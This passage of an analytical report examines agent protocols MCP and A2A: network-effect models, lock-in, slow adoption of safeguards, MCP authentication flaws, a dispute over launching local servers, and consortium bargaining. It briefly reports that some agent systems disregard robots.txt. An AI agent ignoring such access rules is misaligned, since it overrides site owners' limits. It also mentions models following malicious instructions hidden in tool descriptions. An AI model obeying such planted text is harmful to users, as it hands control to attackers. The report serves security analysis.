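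Even if accurate, the 91.5% figure could include servers that restrict access, because a server can skip MCP's system and require its own password or key. A better scan would take a random sample of public servers, send each a request without credentials, and count the refusals. It would also record what the open servers do, because identifying callers matters much more for a server that can issue refunds than for a weather service.

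Drawing that sample would take some work. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers in February 2026. An external scan would also miss servers that run only on a user's own machine or inside a company's network.

### Is a small core the right choice?

MCP's maintainers have reasonable grounds for wanting a small core. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* explains that every capability in the core gives implementers more to understand and maintain, even if they need only a fraction of it. Another argument is that the host deals with the user, so it can show a question and wait for an answer, while a remote server cannot confirm that anyone read it. Xiong and colleagues similarly call MCP a necessary interoperability layer but not a complete governance solution, and consider it easiest to defend in production when the host adds its own explicit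 controls.

When one person uses one application, it is largely right to leave out a universal MUST on consent, because a server could not check whether it was followed. The host can do more with confirmation prompts, access tokens that grant narrow permissions, and a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach.

The argument is weaker when the work spans more than one company. The Lisbon booking has two hosts, one run by the travel company and one by the hotel. The hotel's engineers may assume the travel program obtained the traveller's consent, while the travel company's engineers may assume the hotel will ask before charging the card. Both companies could follow the advice on host-side controls within their own systems without either one asking the traveller.

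A server can check a token on every request, so the difficulty of checking consent doesn't explain why authorisation is optional. The maintainers could have required authorisation for any server that moves money or deletes records, and left it optional for weather services. Someone would have to define those categories, and some servers would escape the rule because owners would classify their own. Even so, a customer or an auditor would have a definite requirement to cite.

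A small core protocol could also define a format for approvals without requiring anyone to send them, as MCP already does for trace identifiers. With an optional field for proof of approval, every payment server could require the same format without first negotiating an extension. The main objection is that the first format might be poor and hard to replace, which favours trying it as an extension until several companies have used it. That is a good reason to delay adding the field to the core for a year or so, but a weaker reason to leave it out permanently.

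The host also has a commercial reason to do less than it should, because confirmation prompts annoy people. A travel program that interrupts its users five times per booking may lose them to one that never interrupts them.

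## Whether the market will settle on one agent protocol

Since the 1980s, economists have had an explanation of how a market can settle on one standard without anybody planning it. It assumes that a company gains more from a protocol when other companies use it too, that switching protocols later is expensive, and that companies choose the protocol they expect others to choose. A widespread belief that one protocol will win therefore helps it to win. If all three assumptions hold, an early lead grows until the market tips and even companies that would have preferred the rival join the leader. The lead then becomes permanent.

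### The models behind the argument

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) distinguishes direct from indirect network effects. A telephone becomes more useful directly as more households join the network, while a computer becomes more useful indirectly, because a popular model attracts people who write software for it. A2A is like the telephone, since the travel program can delegate only to agents that use the same protocol. MCP is more like the computer. The travel program gains nothing immediate when a rival travel program adopts MCP, but as more such programs adopt it, a payment company has more reason to build an MCP server.

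In Katz and Shapiro's model, a customer will pay a basic amount for a product, plus an extra amount that rises with the number of users they expect it to have. Firms then decide how much to sell, and the only outcomes that count are those in which customers' expectations turn out to be right. If all the products work together, there is exactly one such outcome, and the firms share the market equally. Otherwise, there can be several. With the same costs and the same customers, one firm may take the whole market or several may survive, depending on what customers expected.

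The model also predicts that firms with large networks or good reputations will tend to oppose compatibility, even when society as a whole would gain from it, while firms with small networks will tend to favour it, sometimes even when society as a whole would be worse off.

*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) examines why an industry may stay with an old technology after a better one appears. During a gradual transition, the first companies to switch bear most of the burden of being incompatible with everyone else. This can produce "excess inertia", in which nobody wants to go first. "Excess momentum" is also possible, in which newcomers rush to the new technology and strand those who still use the old one. In Farrell and Saloner's 1985 model, inertia comes from a lack of information. Every firm may favour the new technology, but none knows that the others do, so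 each waits for somebody else to start.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) added a role for chance. In its model, adopters arrive in random order, some with a natural preference for one technology and some for the other, and each technology improves as more people adopt it. A run of early adopters with the same preference can put one technology permanently ahead. The winner isn't necessarily the more efficient technology, and it can't be predicted from costs and preferences alone. Ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily reverse the result. Lock-in can happen even sooner when adopters foresee which technology will win.

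### A worked example with 100 adopters

Suppose 100 companies already use either protocol A or protocol B, and one more company is about to choose. It can support only one. Each existing user of a protocol is worth €150 a year to the newcomer as a possible customer or supplier. The newcomer also prefers B's design, and values that difference at €6,000 a year. If *n* companies use A, the newcomer will choose A when

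150*n* > 150(100 − *n*) + 6,000,

which simplifies to *n* > 70. At exactly 70 it has no reason to prefer either. At 71 it joins A, although it likes B better. That enlarges A's lead, so the next company with the same taste has an even stronger reason to join A. The same arithmetic favours B once A's share drops below 30%. Between 30% and 70%, every company follows its own taste.

A needs a lead of more than 40 companies to tip the market, and that lead is a smaller share of a larger market. A would need more than 90% of 50 adopters, but only a little over 52% of 1,000. A growing market therefore becomes easier to tip, as long as each extra user is worth as much as the last. Katz and Shapiro assume instead that each extra user adds less. Suppose a travel program needs 30 hotels in Lisbon and gains nothing from a 31st. A's network is then never worth more than €4,500, so companies that prefer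 B never switch, and both protocols survive.

Chance alone is slow to tip this market. If companies are evenly split between two protocols and arrive in random order, the probability that either protocol gets more than 40 companies ahead within the first 100 arrivals is below 1 in 10,000. One eventually will, but it takes about 1,700 arrivals on average. But a large company that brings 50 partners with it can tip the market in a day.

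The same numbers show how hard it is to leave a shared protocol. Suppose all 100 companies now use A, and an improved B would make each of them €8,000 a year better off if they all moved. A company that moves alone gains €8,000 but loses 99 partners, together worth €14,850 a year, so it stays. Twenty-three companies would have to move at a loss before the twenty-fourth gained by following them.

### What remains of lock-in after the QWERTY dispute

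The QWERTY keyboard is the usual example of a market stuck with a bad standard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that typists' training and typewriter layouts had to match. Typists learned the layout that most offices had, offices bought machines to suit most typists, and neither group could cheaply undo its investment. On this account, competition pushed the industry to standardise too early on the wrong system. The evidence that QWERTY was the wrong system came largely from tests of the rival Dvorak layout, including a US Navy test that favoured Dvorak.

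*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) re-examined the typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. MIT's *The Dvorak Keyboard*, which explains the reasoning behind Dvorak's layout, concedes that the Navy's experiments were biased at best and fabricated at worst. A properly controlled study commissioned by the US government in the 1950s found no advantage in retraining typists on Dvorak.

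Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular version of the critics' case, separates the claim that the past influences the future, which is hard to dispute, from the much stronger claim that the past locks markets into choices that no longer make sense. Liebowitz and Margolis had proposed a strict test for the stronger claim in 1995. People must have known of a better option that was worth its cost at the time and still have failed to take it, so a choice that looks bad only in hindsight does not count.

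This reply weakens the keyboard example more than the theory. Whatever the truth about keyboards, staying with A in the worked example is stable even though everybody would gain from a joint move. David later argued that researchers can test whether history affected an outcome, but that quantifying the effect is much harder because it requires knowing how the alternative would have turned out.

But the critics have a good point about incentives. If switching would make 100 companies much better off, somebody can profit by organising the switch, for instance by paying the first 23 to move. Lock-in is most plausible where the gain from switching is thinly spread or goes to people who have no say in the choice. The traveller in the Lisbon booking is one of those people, because the travel company and the hotel choose the protocol.

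### How far MCP and A2A have tipped

MCP fits the tipping story well. OpenAI began to support it in March 2025, four months after its release, while a direct competitor still owned it. This seems to conflict with Katz and Shapiro's prediction that firms with large networks resist compatibility. OpenAI probably supported MCP because it sells access to models and has no protocol to sell. Every MCP tool that someone else builds makes OpenAI's products more useful at no cost to OpenAI. OpenAI corresponds to the large company in the worked example that arrives with its partners.

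*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counts 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, and calls MCP the dominant open protocol for agent tools. The study also contains an example of an indirect network effect. An unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub on 5 December 2024, within weeks of MCP's release. Anthropic added ready-made calendar tools to its own chatbot only in April 2025, and OpenAI in August 2025.

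More recent counts use different methods. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) took two complete snapshots of a registry of MCP servers. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) searched more widely, using software packages, directories, configuration files and public logs of web security certificates.

| Date | Subject of the count | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
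| February 2026 | Public tools created since MCP's release | 177,436 | Stein |
| 14 July 2026 | Servers in the registry | 16,548 | *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* |
| 22 August 2026 | Servers in the registry | 24,135 | *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* |
| November 2026 | Remote addresses listed for MCP servers | 332,130 | Pouryousef and colleagues |
| November 2026 | Remote addresses that answered without credentials | 101,363 | Pouryousef and colleagues |
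| November 2026 | Tools on the servers that answered | 1,179,788 | Pouryousef and colleagues |

Only the two registry figures are directly comparable, and they show 46% growth in 39 days. The other rows count different things, so they don't show a trend.

The table also measures supply rather than use. Software development accounts for 67% of the tools in Stein's count and 90% of downloads, so MCP's network is much larger for a programmer than for a hotel. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 servers. Pouryousef and colleagues called 355,460 tools that only read data, and about 60% of them returned at least one usable result.

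The evidence for A2A is weaker. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the protocol and that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built support for it into their cloud platforms. That makes A2A easy for many companies to try. But an organisation can back a protocol without using it much, and the announcement doesn't give the number of working agents or delegated tasks.

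The best evidence that the market for delegation is tipping is the end of IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP). According to Bucknall and colleagues, IBM released ACP in March 2025, a month before Google released A2A for much the same job. By August, ACP had merged into A2A, as the models would predict, and A2A's announcement now lists IBM's BeeAI among the developer frameworks that support it. ACP's head start of a few weeks was evidently not decisive. Expectations about which company could bring more partners may have mattered more, although a merger is also a negotiated deal, not just a result of competition.

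In September 2025, before the same organization hosted both MCP and A2A, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) warned of growing fragmentation in *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective*. They said leading companies were duplicating one another's work and producing siloed designs that could not easily interact. There is also less competition than the five protocols that Kang and Diponegoro compared in June 2026 suggest. ACP was gone and two of the others were built for different jobs, so only the Agent Network Protocol was a direct rival to A2A.

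### Why one protocol need not take everything

Xiong and colleagues describe agent standards as a stack of layers, where one standard need not displace the others. MCP and A2A occupy different layers, and growth in one can increase use of the other. For example, a hotel's agent that receives more bookings through A2A also makes more calls to payment tools through MCP. If network effects work as modeled, the market could settle on two protocols, one for each layer.

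MCP, which has the larger network, could still take over part of A2A's work if enough companies offered their agents as MCP tools. A hotel, for example, could offer its whole booking agent as a single tool, and MCP's Tasks extension already handles long-running jobs. A2A seems less likely to take over MCP's work, because a payment tool that carries out one charge would gain little from an agent card or a conversation.

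The worked example also assumed that a company can support only one protocol, but Google and Amazon support both. Suppose a second protocol costs €3,000 a year to run. A company that uses A will add B if this lets it reach more than 20 additional companies. With the market split 60 to 40, nearly every company would pay for both, and neither protocol would have to disappear.

The market can also settle on one protocol after a period in which companies support both. Once nearly every user of B has added A, a newcomer can reach almost the whole market with A alone and has little reason to support B. Both protocols will last only if enough companies decline to add A, or if B does something that A can't.

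A gateway, which is a program that translates messages between the two protocols, weakens the pressure further. Suppose users of A can reach users of B through a gateway that loses a fifth of the benefit, so a partner on the other protocol is worth €120 instead of €150. Each company in A's lead then gives a newcomer only €30 of extra value. To win over a company that prefers B by €6,000, A would need a lead of more than 200 companies, which is impossible with 100 adopters.

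Software can bridge incompatible standards much more easily than a railway can. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, uses track gauge as an example of a network effect, since a gauge is worth more to a railway when more connecting lines use it. A train built for a different gauge needs new wheels or new track, while a message in the wrong format needs only a program to rewrite it.

### Language models as translators

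*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) argues that language models make such programs almost free. A model can read two data formats, infer which fields correspond and write code to convert one into the other. If a service offers no interface for software, an agent can use its website as a person would. On WebArena, a test of tasks on realistic websites, the best score rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for people. The paper concludes that platforms will no longer be able to keep users by refusing to connect. In case the ecosystem fragments, it recommends that agent software include adapters between A2A, MCP and any later protocols.

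Stein's data support the premise that writing these connections has become cheap. The share of new MCP servers built with AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. But the data also show why cheap code doesn't settle how many protocols there will be, since developers used it to build for the leading protocol, MCP. If the cost of a second protocol in the worked example falls from €3,000 a year to €300, a company on A will add B to reach three more partners, and a company on B will add A just as readily, so lock-in weakens in both directions.

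Writing code is also only part of the work of connecting. The hotel still has to check who its new partners are, issue credentials and agree on who pays when a booking goes wrong. Marro and Torr acknowledge that a model may invent a correspondence between fields or omit an important one, that the error may go unnoticed, and that a small change on either side can break an adapter. They also think lock-in could reappear one level up, with whichever company supplies the agents people use to reach everything else.

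Translation errors matter more for safety requirements than for most other content. Losing the traveller's request for a quiet room causes a minor inconvenience, but if an adapter loses the €320 spending limit, a containment requirement disappears and the rest of the booking may still go through. A signed permission is even harder to translate because the signature covers its exact content. If an adapter rewrites the permission in another format, the signature becomes invalid, and the adapter can't sign in the travel company's name. It has to pass on the original unchanged, and the receiving side needs a place for it and a way to check it. Two protocols can therefore be interoperable enough to take a booking even though the safeguards of one are lost in translation.

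Agent providers may not converge on common standards, and may not abide by them, according to a research agenda that followed a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. More than 100 researchers, company staff and officials contributed to it. The concern about convergence already looks too pessimistic for connections to tools, where the largest developers all support MCP. The concern about compliance has better support, since the agenda also notes that some popular agent systems disregard robots.txt, the file that lists which pages of a website automated visitors should leave alone. The file's format is an old and widely shared standard, but an agent that ignores the file can usually read those pages anyway.

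On present evidence, the market will very likely settle on one protocol for tools, and more likely than not on one for delegation. Adapters will probably connect systems that use other protocols. MCP is also less fixed than QWERTY, because its maintainers can rewrite it, as they did in July 2026, without losing its users. Their power over the design may therefore prove more permanent than any particular design.

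### What the market selects for

The safer protocol has no inherent advantage in the models of Katz and Shapiro, Farrell and Saloner, or Arthur. A company weighs a protocol's design, its cost and the partners it brings, so safety counts only as far as it is worth something to that company. A bank may well choose a protocol for its access controls, because the bank loses money when an intruder gets in. But when a hotel's agent charges a card without the traveller's approval, much of the loss falls on the traveller, who had no say in choosing the protocol.

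The timing of a safety rule matters a lot to the protocol's sponsor. Suppose protocols A and B both start with no users, and half of all companies prefer A while the other half prefer B, in each case by €6,000 a year. A's sponsor then requires signed proof of approval with every payment, which costs each user €1,500 a year. Companies that prefer A will now choose B once B leads by more than 30 users, and companies that prefer B will choose A only once A leads by more than 50. Without the rule, both thresholds would be 40. If the two kinds of company arrive in random order, the rule cuts A's chance of winning the market from 50% to about 38%.

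Suppose instead that the sponsor waits until A is 60 companies ahead before it imposes the same rule. A's larger network is then worth an extra €9,000 a year to a newcomer. A company that prefers B gives up €6,000 in design value and pays €1,500 for compliance if it joins A. That total of €7,500 is less than €9,000, so it still joins, and A loses no newcomers because of the rule.

A sponsor that wants its protocol to win therefore has a reason to leave out burdensome requirements at the start and add them later, even if it sincerely cares about safety. MCP's optional authorisation and A2A's optional proof of payment approval fit this pattern but don't prove it, because both projects have reasonable engineering grounds for a small core. Adding a requirement later also creates problems for everyone else, because by then many companies will have built systems that don't meet it.

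Advertising is a small-scale example of what can develop inside a successful protocol in the meantime. Pouryousef and colleagues found evidence of advertisements on only 579 of the 101,363 open addresses they examined, or 0.57%. But only 9.3% of the 6,499 advertisements they collected carried an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links concealed where they led. A travel program that asks a server with unlabelled advertisements for hotels in Lisbon could recommend one that had paid for its placement without the traveller knowing.

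The proposed remedy, a standard label for advertisements in MCP results, depends on the market settling on one protocol. The companies that run the servers insert most of these advertisements themselves, so a rule for advertising networks would miss them. MCP is the only interface that all the servers share. With a standard label, every travel program could look for the same field and show it to the traveller, even if the model's answer left it out. A single group of maintainers could add the label to a dominant protocol, whereas five competing protocols would require persuading five groups. Those maintainers could make the change with little risk of losing users, who would have few alternatives, but they would also face little competitive pressure to make it.

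## Why protective features are adopted late

When a protocol's maintainers add a protective rule, thousands of companies have to build it into their software. Each compares the safeguard's cost with its own savings, but much of the saving often goes to others. Economists call harm that falls on others an external cost.

Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), observed that a system is especially likely to fail if those responsible for protecting it don't bear the cost of a failure. In one of their examples, card fraud, US banks generally had to refund a disputed transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually insist that their cash machines were secure and that a customer who complained must be mistaken or lying. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, apparently because staff became careless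 when they knew that complaints would not be taken seriously.

A protocol's sponsor has a reason to put off burdensome rules until it dominates the market. Customers cannot easily correct this by choosing safer products, because most of them can't tell secure software from insecure software, and often the vendor can't either. Anderson and Moore observed that once platform owners dominate a market, they commonly add too much security, to lock customers in. Late safeguards therefore deserve some suspicion. For example, a rule that only verified clients may connect could protect users but also shut out small rivals.

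### A safeguard that mostly protects others

Suppose 101 companies run agents that do business with one another. A safeguard against intruders costs the company that adopts it €10 a day and saves that company €4. It also saves the other 100 companies €15 a day in total, because an intruder who takes over one company's agent can use it to defraud the rest. The safeguard prevents €19 of losses for €10, so it is worth having. But a company that adopts it alone is €6 a day worse off, so no company adopts it.

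If all 101 companies adopted the safeguard, each would pay €10 a day, save €4 and gain €15 from the others' safeguards, leaving it €9 better off. Any one of them could still drop the safeguard, keep the €15 and be another €6 a day better off. Companies therefore can't rely much on each other's promises to adopt unless someone checks that they are kept.

Companies can change this by refusing to deal with unprotected partners. Let each company's business with the other 100 be worth €30 a day, or 30 cents per partner. If a share *s* of them refuse unprotected partners, a company without the safeguard loses 30*s*. Adopting pays when

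4 + 30*s* > 10,

which means when more than 20% refuse. With business worth €60 a day the threshold falls to 10%, and with business worth €6 or less no amount of refusal makes the safeguard pay.

The hard part is getting the first 21 companies to refuse unprotected partners. A company that turns one away gives up 30 cents of business and avoids only 15 cents of fraud, so refusing also loses money. A single partner that accounts for more than a fifth of everyone's business could break the deadlock, as could anything that brings the price of the safeguard below €4.

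The example assumes the €15 goes to other companies in the group. If it goes to travellers instead, each company is €6 a day worse off even when all of them adopt. The companies then have no common interest in an agreement, so pressure to adopt has to come from somebody who represents the travellers.

Some safeguards also fail unless everyone adopts them. Anderson and Moore compare these to a city wall on which each family guards one stretch, so the city's safety depends on the laziest family. Similarly, when a passport number passes from a travel company to a hotel and then to a taxi firm, each agent added to the chain is another place where it can leak.

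### Four slow adoptions on the internet

Bucknall and colleagues collected four cases in which an improved internet protocol existed long before most people used it.

| Protocol | What it provides | Published | Use | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Encryption between a browser and a website | 2000 | 30–45% of pages opened in Chrome in 2015, 95–99% in 2020 | Certificates were expensive and hard to install |
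| IPv6 | A successor to IPv4, the internet's older addressing system | 1998 | About 50% of Google's users in 2026 | It is not compatible with IPv4, which makes early adoption costly |
| DNSSEC | Signatures for the directory that turns site names into addresses | 2005 | Below 10% in 2026 | Adopters gain little until others adopt |
| RPKI | Protection for the system that routes traffic between networks | 2012 | About 50% in 2026 | Separate organisations have to coordinate |

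These rates measure different things. The IPv6 figure is the share of people who reach Google's services over IPv6, which Ford (2026) puts at 50.10% on 28 March 2026, the first time it passed half. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) cautions that adoption is far from even across the world. IPv6 is also an awkward example of a safeguard, because its main purpose is to supply more addresses. It is better evidence of how much incompatibility slows a change.

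DNSSEC and secure routing are stronger evidence for the external-cost explanation because Anderson and Moore named both in 2006, without knowing what would follow, as protections that existed but lacked adopters. Bucknall and colleagues picked their cases after seeing how slow adoption had been. Anderson and Moore contrasted DNSSEC and secure routing with SSH, which secures remote logins, and IPsec, which secures traffic between networks. SSH and IPsec had already spread because a company that installed them benefited even if no other company did. Fax machines had spread the same way, as companies first bought them to connect their own offices. Twenty years after Anderson and Moore wrote, DNSSEC adoption is still below 10%, and secure routing has only recently reached half.

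### What ended the delay for HTTPS

Netscape, an early browser maker, was developing encryption for web traffic around 1996. Yet according to Bucknall and colleagues, half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default in 2017, and most smaller sites did not support HTTPS at all. A site owner had to buy a certificate to prove the site's identity and then install it, and even experts found the installation difficult. Owners had to take on this expense and work even though visitors bore much of the risk that somebody would read or alter what they sent.

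Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with ending the delay, each of which removed a different obstacle. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate issuer, cut the direct cost of adoption by giving certificates away and automating the process of getting them. In the worked example, this is like lowering the €10 cost to below €4, at which point a company adopts the safeguard for its own benefit.

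Browser warnings removed the advantage of running a site without a certificate, though they did not change the certificate's price. Most visitors had never noticed whether a site was encrypted, so owners lost nothing by ignoring encryption. Once browsers displayed a warning, owners could expect some visitors to leave, so part of the risk to visitors now fell on owners as lost business.

The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. Agencies could no longer save money by waiting, and their managers didn't have to justify an expense that other agencies were avoiding. Of the three changes, this requirement had the narrowest direct reach because it applied only to federal sites. All three came within a few years of one another, so it is unclear from the record how much each contributed.

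Adoption was then fast. Cloudwards' *Google Chrome Will Make HTTPS Default in October 2026* gives Google's figures for the rise in HTTPS use between 2015 and 2020, and reports that progress has since levelled off. The figures count pages opened, so they give large sites more weight than small ones. Most of the pages still opened without HTTPS are on private networks, because certificates for those sites are still hard to get. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (October 2025) announced in *HTTPS by default* that Chrome would ask users for permission before first opening any public site without HTTPS. They scheduled the change for October 2026, 26 years after the standard appeared.

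### MCP's change of registration method

MCP's maintainers have already had to replace one protective feature while the protocol was growing. An authorisation server needs to identify a client program before issuing it an access token. *Evolving OAuth Client Registration in the Model Context Protocol* (Carleton, 2025) explains that this is hard because nobody can know in advance which clients will connect to which servers. The March 2025 version of MCP therefore recommended Dynamic Client Registration, which lets unknown clients register automatically.

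This method left much of the security work to server developers, many of whom lacked the expertise to do it correctly. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 115 of the 119 servers tested (96.6%) had a flaw in dynamic registration, and all 119 had at least one authentication flaw.

The 96.6% figure applies to the 119 servers tested, not to all MCP servers. Zhou and colleagues started with 7,973 live servers, of which 2,428 used OAuth, the token system on which MCP's authorisation rules are based. They kept the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration, then removed duplicates and servers they could not test. They dropped 316 servers with strict company access controls, so the remaining servers were probably less well protected than average. Even so, 115 of the 119 had the flaw, which is too many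 to blame on a few careless developers, and the method evidently required more than most developers were willing to do.

In July 2025, *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025) proposed replacing dynamic registration with a method in which a client identifies itself by the web address of a file that describes it. According to slides from an IETF meeting, the IETF had taken up the same method and MCP planned to launch it on 25 November 2025. The November version of MCP made it the preferred choice for clients and servers with no earlier relationship, and kept dynamic registration as a fallback for older software.

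Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, deprecates dynamic registration, meaning new software should avoid it. But clients and authorisation servers MAY still support it as a fallback, and the specification only recommends the replacement (SHOULD).

The maintainers changed their recommendation within eight months, which is very fast by the internet's standards. Removing the old method is slower because a server operator who switches it off loses every client that can't register another way, while much of the harm from a flaw, if the method stays on, falls on users whose accounts an intruder can reach. Adding the new method alongside the old one does little to protect those users, because an intruder can keep using the old one.

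### The dispute over launching local servers

The second case, from April 2026, is an argument about responsibility. A local MCP server runs on the user's computer, and the client program starts it. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reported that MCP's official software kits left this startup step open to abuse. The two numbers in the title are OX's estimates of how far the problem could reach, and OX sells protection against it. But OX also demonstrated the problem on six live commercial platforms.

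OX wanted Anthropic to change the official kits, arguing that one change there would protect every program built on them. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* gives OX's longer paraphrase of Anthropic's answer, which is that the design is a secure default and developers are responsible for checking what they feed into it.

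TechTalks' *Anthropic's MCP vulnerability* (2026) reports that Microsoft and LangChain, which makes a toolkit for AI applications, also considered the behaviour intentional. LangChain held application developers responsible, while makers of code editors argued that users must decide which projects to trust. Each answer moved responsibility further from the protocol, to people with less expertise.

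Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains that the kits do not try to protect the client and the server from each other, because a malicious local server can already do harm once the user has run it. Anyone who wants to limit a local server's powers has to enforce those limits separately. This reasoning is coherent when a user knowingly starts a program, but less convincing when somebody else has influenced which program starts.

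Anderson and Moore cite a principle from legal theory that liability should go to the party that can best manage the risk. Developers know what their application needs to start, which the maintainers can't know, but the maintainers can change a default once for everybody. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that GitHub's installation withstood OX's tests, so a careful developer can handle the problem. But OX succeeded against so many other installations that leaving it to each developer clearly isn't working.

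Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, suggested to TechTalks that the kits block the risky behaviour by default and let developers enable it through a clearly labelled setting. This looks like the best available division of responsibility, because the default would protect people who never think about the question, and developers who changed it would do so deliberately.

OX's stricter proposal, under which clients would start only approved servers, would have required much more work. Bucknall and colleagues point out that it would have broken the way every existing local server starts. Each server's developer would have had to publish a new file, and client makers would have had to enforce the rule. The work required grows quickly as new servers appear. The registry of MCP servers gained 7,587 entries in 39 days in the summer of 2026. If half of those were local servers and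 each needed two hours of work, waiting those 39 days added about 7,600 hours of work.

Under a separate Model Context Protocol proposal, client programs would have to get the user's explicit consent before installing a local server, and show exactly what they are about to run. This is easier to adopt because existing servers don't have to change. But it leaves the judgement to the user, who is usually the least able to make it.

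### How far the comparison with the internet holds

Bucknall and colleagues treat the internet's difficulties as a lower bound on what agent protocols could face. This seems too pessimistic for MCP. Replacing routing equipment across thousands of independent networks is slow, while the maker of an agent application can update it for all users in a day. A few hosts also probably account for most MCP clients. If a host that accounts for 25% of a server's business stops using dynamic registration, that alone passes the 20% threshold in the worked example.

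AI coding tools should make conversion easier too, since they already help write most new MCP servers. They can also spread the problem. OX's researchers told TechTalks that AI systems write connecting code well but rarely check whether the underlying design is safe.

A2A's position is closer to the internet's. The hotel, the travel company and the taxi firm each run their own agents, and no single application stands between them and their partners. An improvement to how they delegate work may have to spread one company at a time, as DNSSEC has.

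Bucknall and colleagues note that MCP reached about 70,000 servers in 15 months, while the internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of computers. MCP's maintainers therefore had far less time to correct mistakes while the network was small. Some weaknesses of agents also have no reliable fix yet, such as a model's tendency to follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's description. Free tools and mandates can't spread a fix for these weaknesses until one exists, whereas HTTPS was finished before its long delay in adoption began.

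Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that the conditions for a security deficit in MCP are present, not that the deficit exists. Zhou and colleagues provide some of the missing data. Of the 7,973 servers they examined, 40.55% offered their tools without any authentication, 30.45% used OAuth and 29% used a fixed key or token. These figures are much better evidence than Hyrax's 91.5%.

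Even 40.55% is too high an estimate of the danger, because most of the open servers the team sampled at random were tests or demonstrations, although one exposed more than 5,000 customer records. If repeated scans found that servers that give access to valuable accounts were not moving to the safer registration method, that would be evidence of a deficit like the internet's.

### When the operator gains from less oversight

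An intruder harms the hotel as well as its guests, so the hotel has some reason to pay for security. It also wants to see what its own agent is doing and be able to stop it, but it has less reason to let a traveller or an auditor do the same. Asking the traveller about the final price loses some bookings, and a complete log could prove that the hotel charged a card without permission.

Suppose an approval step costs the hotel €10 a day to run and loses it another €2 a day in bookings. The €4 saving in the earlier example is now a €2 loss, so adopting the step pays only if more than 40% of the hotel's partners refuse to deal with it otherwise. Even if free software cut the running cost to zero, the hotel would still lose €2 a day. Let's Encrypt could succeed by cutting costs because website owners had at least something to gain from encryption.

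A warning like the browser's could work where software can detect that a protective feature is missing, as a browser detects that a site lacks HTTPS. For example, a travel program could warn the traveller when a charge arrives without signed proof of approval.

Making the hotel liable for disputed charges would change its calculation more directly. If it had to refund each one unless it could prove that the traveller had agreed, much as US banks had to do with card fraud, it would want a record of the approval. Losing two disputes a month over €320 bookings would cost it about €21 a day, compared with €12 for the approval step.

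## Bargaining and choice of forum in industry consortia

Companies that would each lose money by adopting a safeguard alone can still gain by adopting it together, and they can agree to do so through a consortium. They first have to settle on one version, which is hard when several members already have their own designs and would have to rebuild their software to use another member's.

Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, attribute the difficulty of agreeing on a standard to unequal gains. Every member gains when products work together, but the member whose design becomes the standard gains more, because its software is ready first and it may own patents that the others have to license. If this extra gain is small, members can agree in one meeting, but if it is large, each pushes for its own design, even though all of them would rather accept a rival's than have no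 standard.

### A race, a committee and a mixture of the two

Suppose a travel platform and a payment company have each designed a format for proving that a traveller approved a charge. The table shows what each company would earn.

| Outcome | Travel platform | Payment company |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the travel platform's format | €30m | €22m |
| Both use the payment company's format | €22m | €30m |
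| Each uses its own format | €8m | €8m |

Each quarter of delay costs each company €3m. They could race, negotiate in a committee, or do some of both.

In a race, each company decides every quarter whether to launch its format permanently or wait. If one launches alone, the other follows, because following earns it €22m and launching a rival format would earn it €8m. If both launch at once, they are stuck with two formats. The race is in equilibrium when each company launches with a probability of one half, because neither can then do better by changing its own behaviour. Launching gives an even chance of €30m or €8m, an average of €19m. Waiting gives an even chance of €22m or another quarter of the same race, which is worth €16m after the €3m cost of delay, so it also averages €19m.

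In a committee, nothing is final until one company gives way. In equilibrium, each concedes at any given meeting with a probability of one quarter. A company that insists has a one-in-four chance of €30m and otherwise goes to another meeting, worth €18m after the delay, so insisting is worth €21m on average. Conceding is worth the same. (If both concede, they have merely swapped positions and have to meet again.)

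In the mixture, the companies meet every quarter, and if the meeting fails, either may launch its format before the next one.

| | Race | Committee | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of ending with one format | 67% | 100% | 81% |
| Average number of quarters | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Value to each company after delay costs | €19m | €21m | €21.7m |

The committee reaches 100% only because this example has no deadline, but the ranking matches the general result in Farrell and Saloner's *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (1988). A committee is more likely than a market race to produce agreement and, although it takes longer, does better even accounting for the delay. Letting members act on their own between meetings improves the outcome further. This mixed system more closely resembles a pure committee when agreement matters more relative to the conflict over whose design wins.

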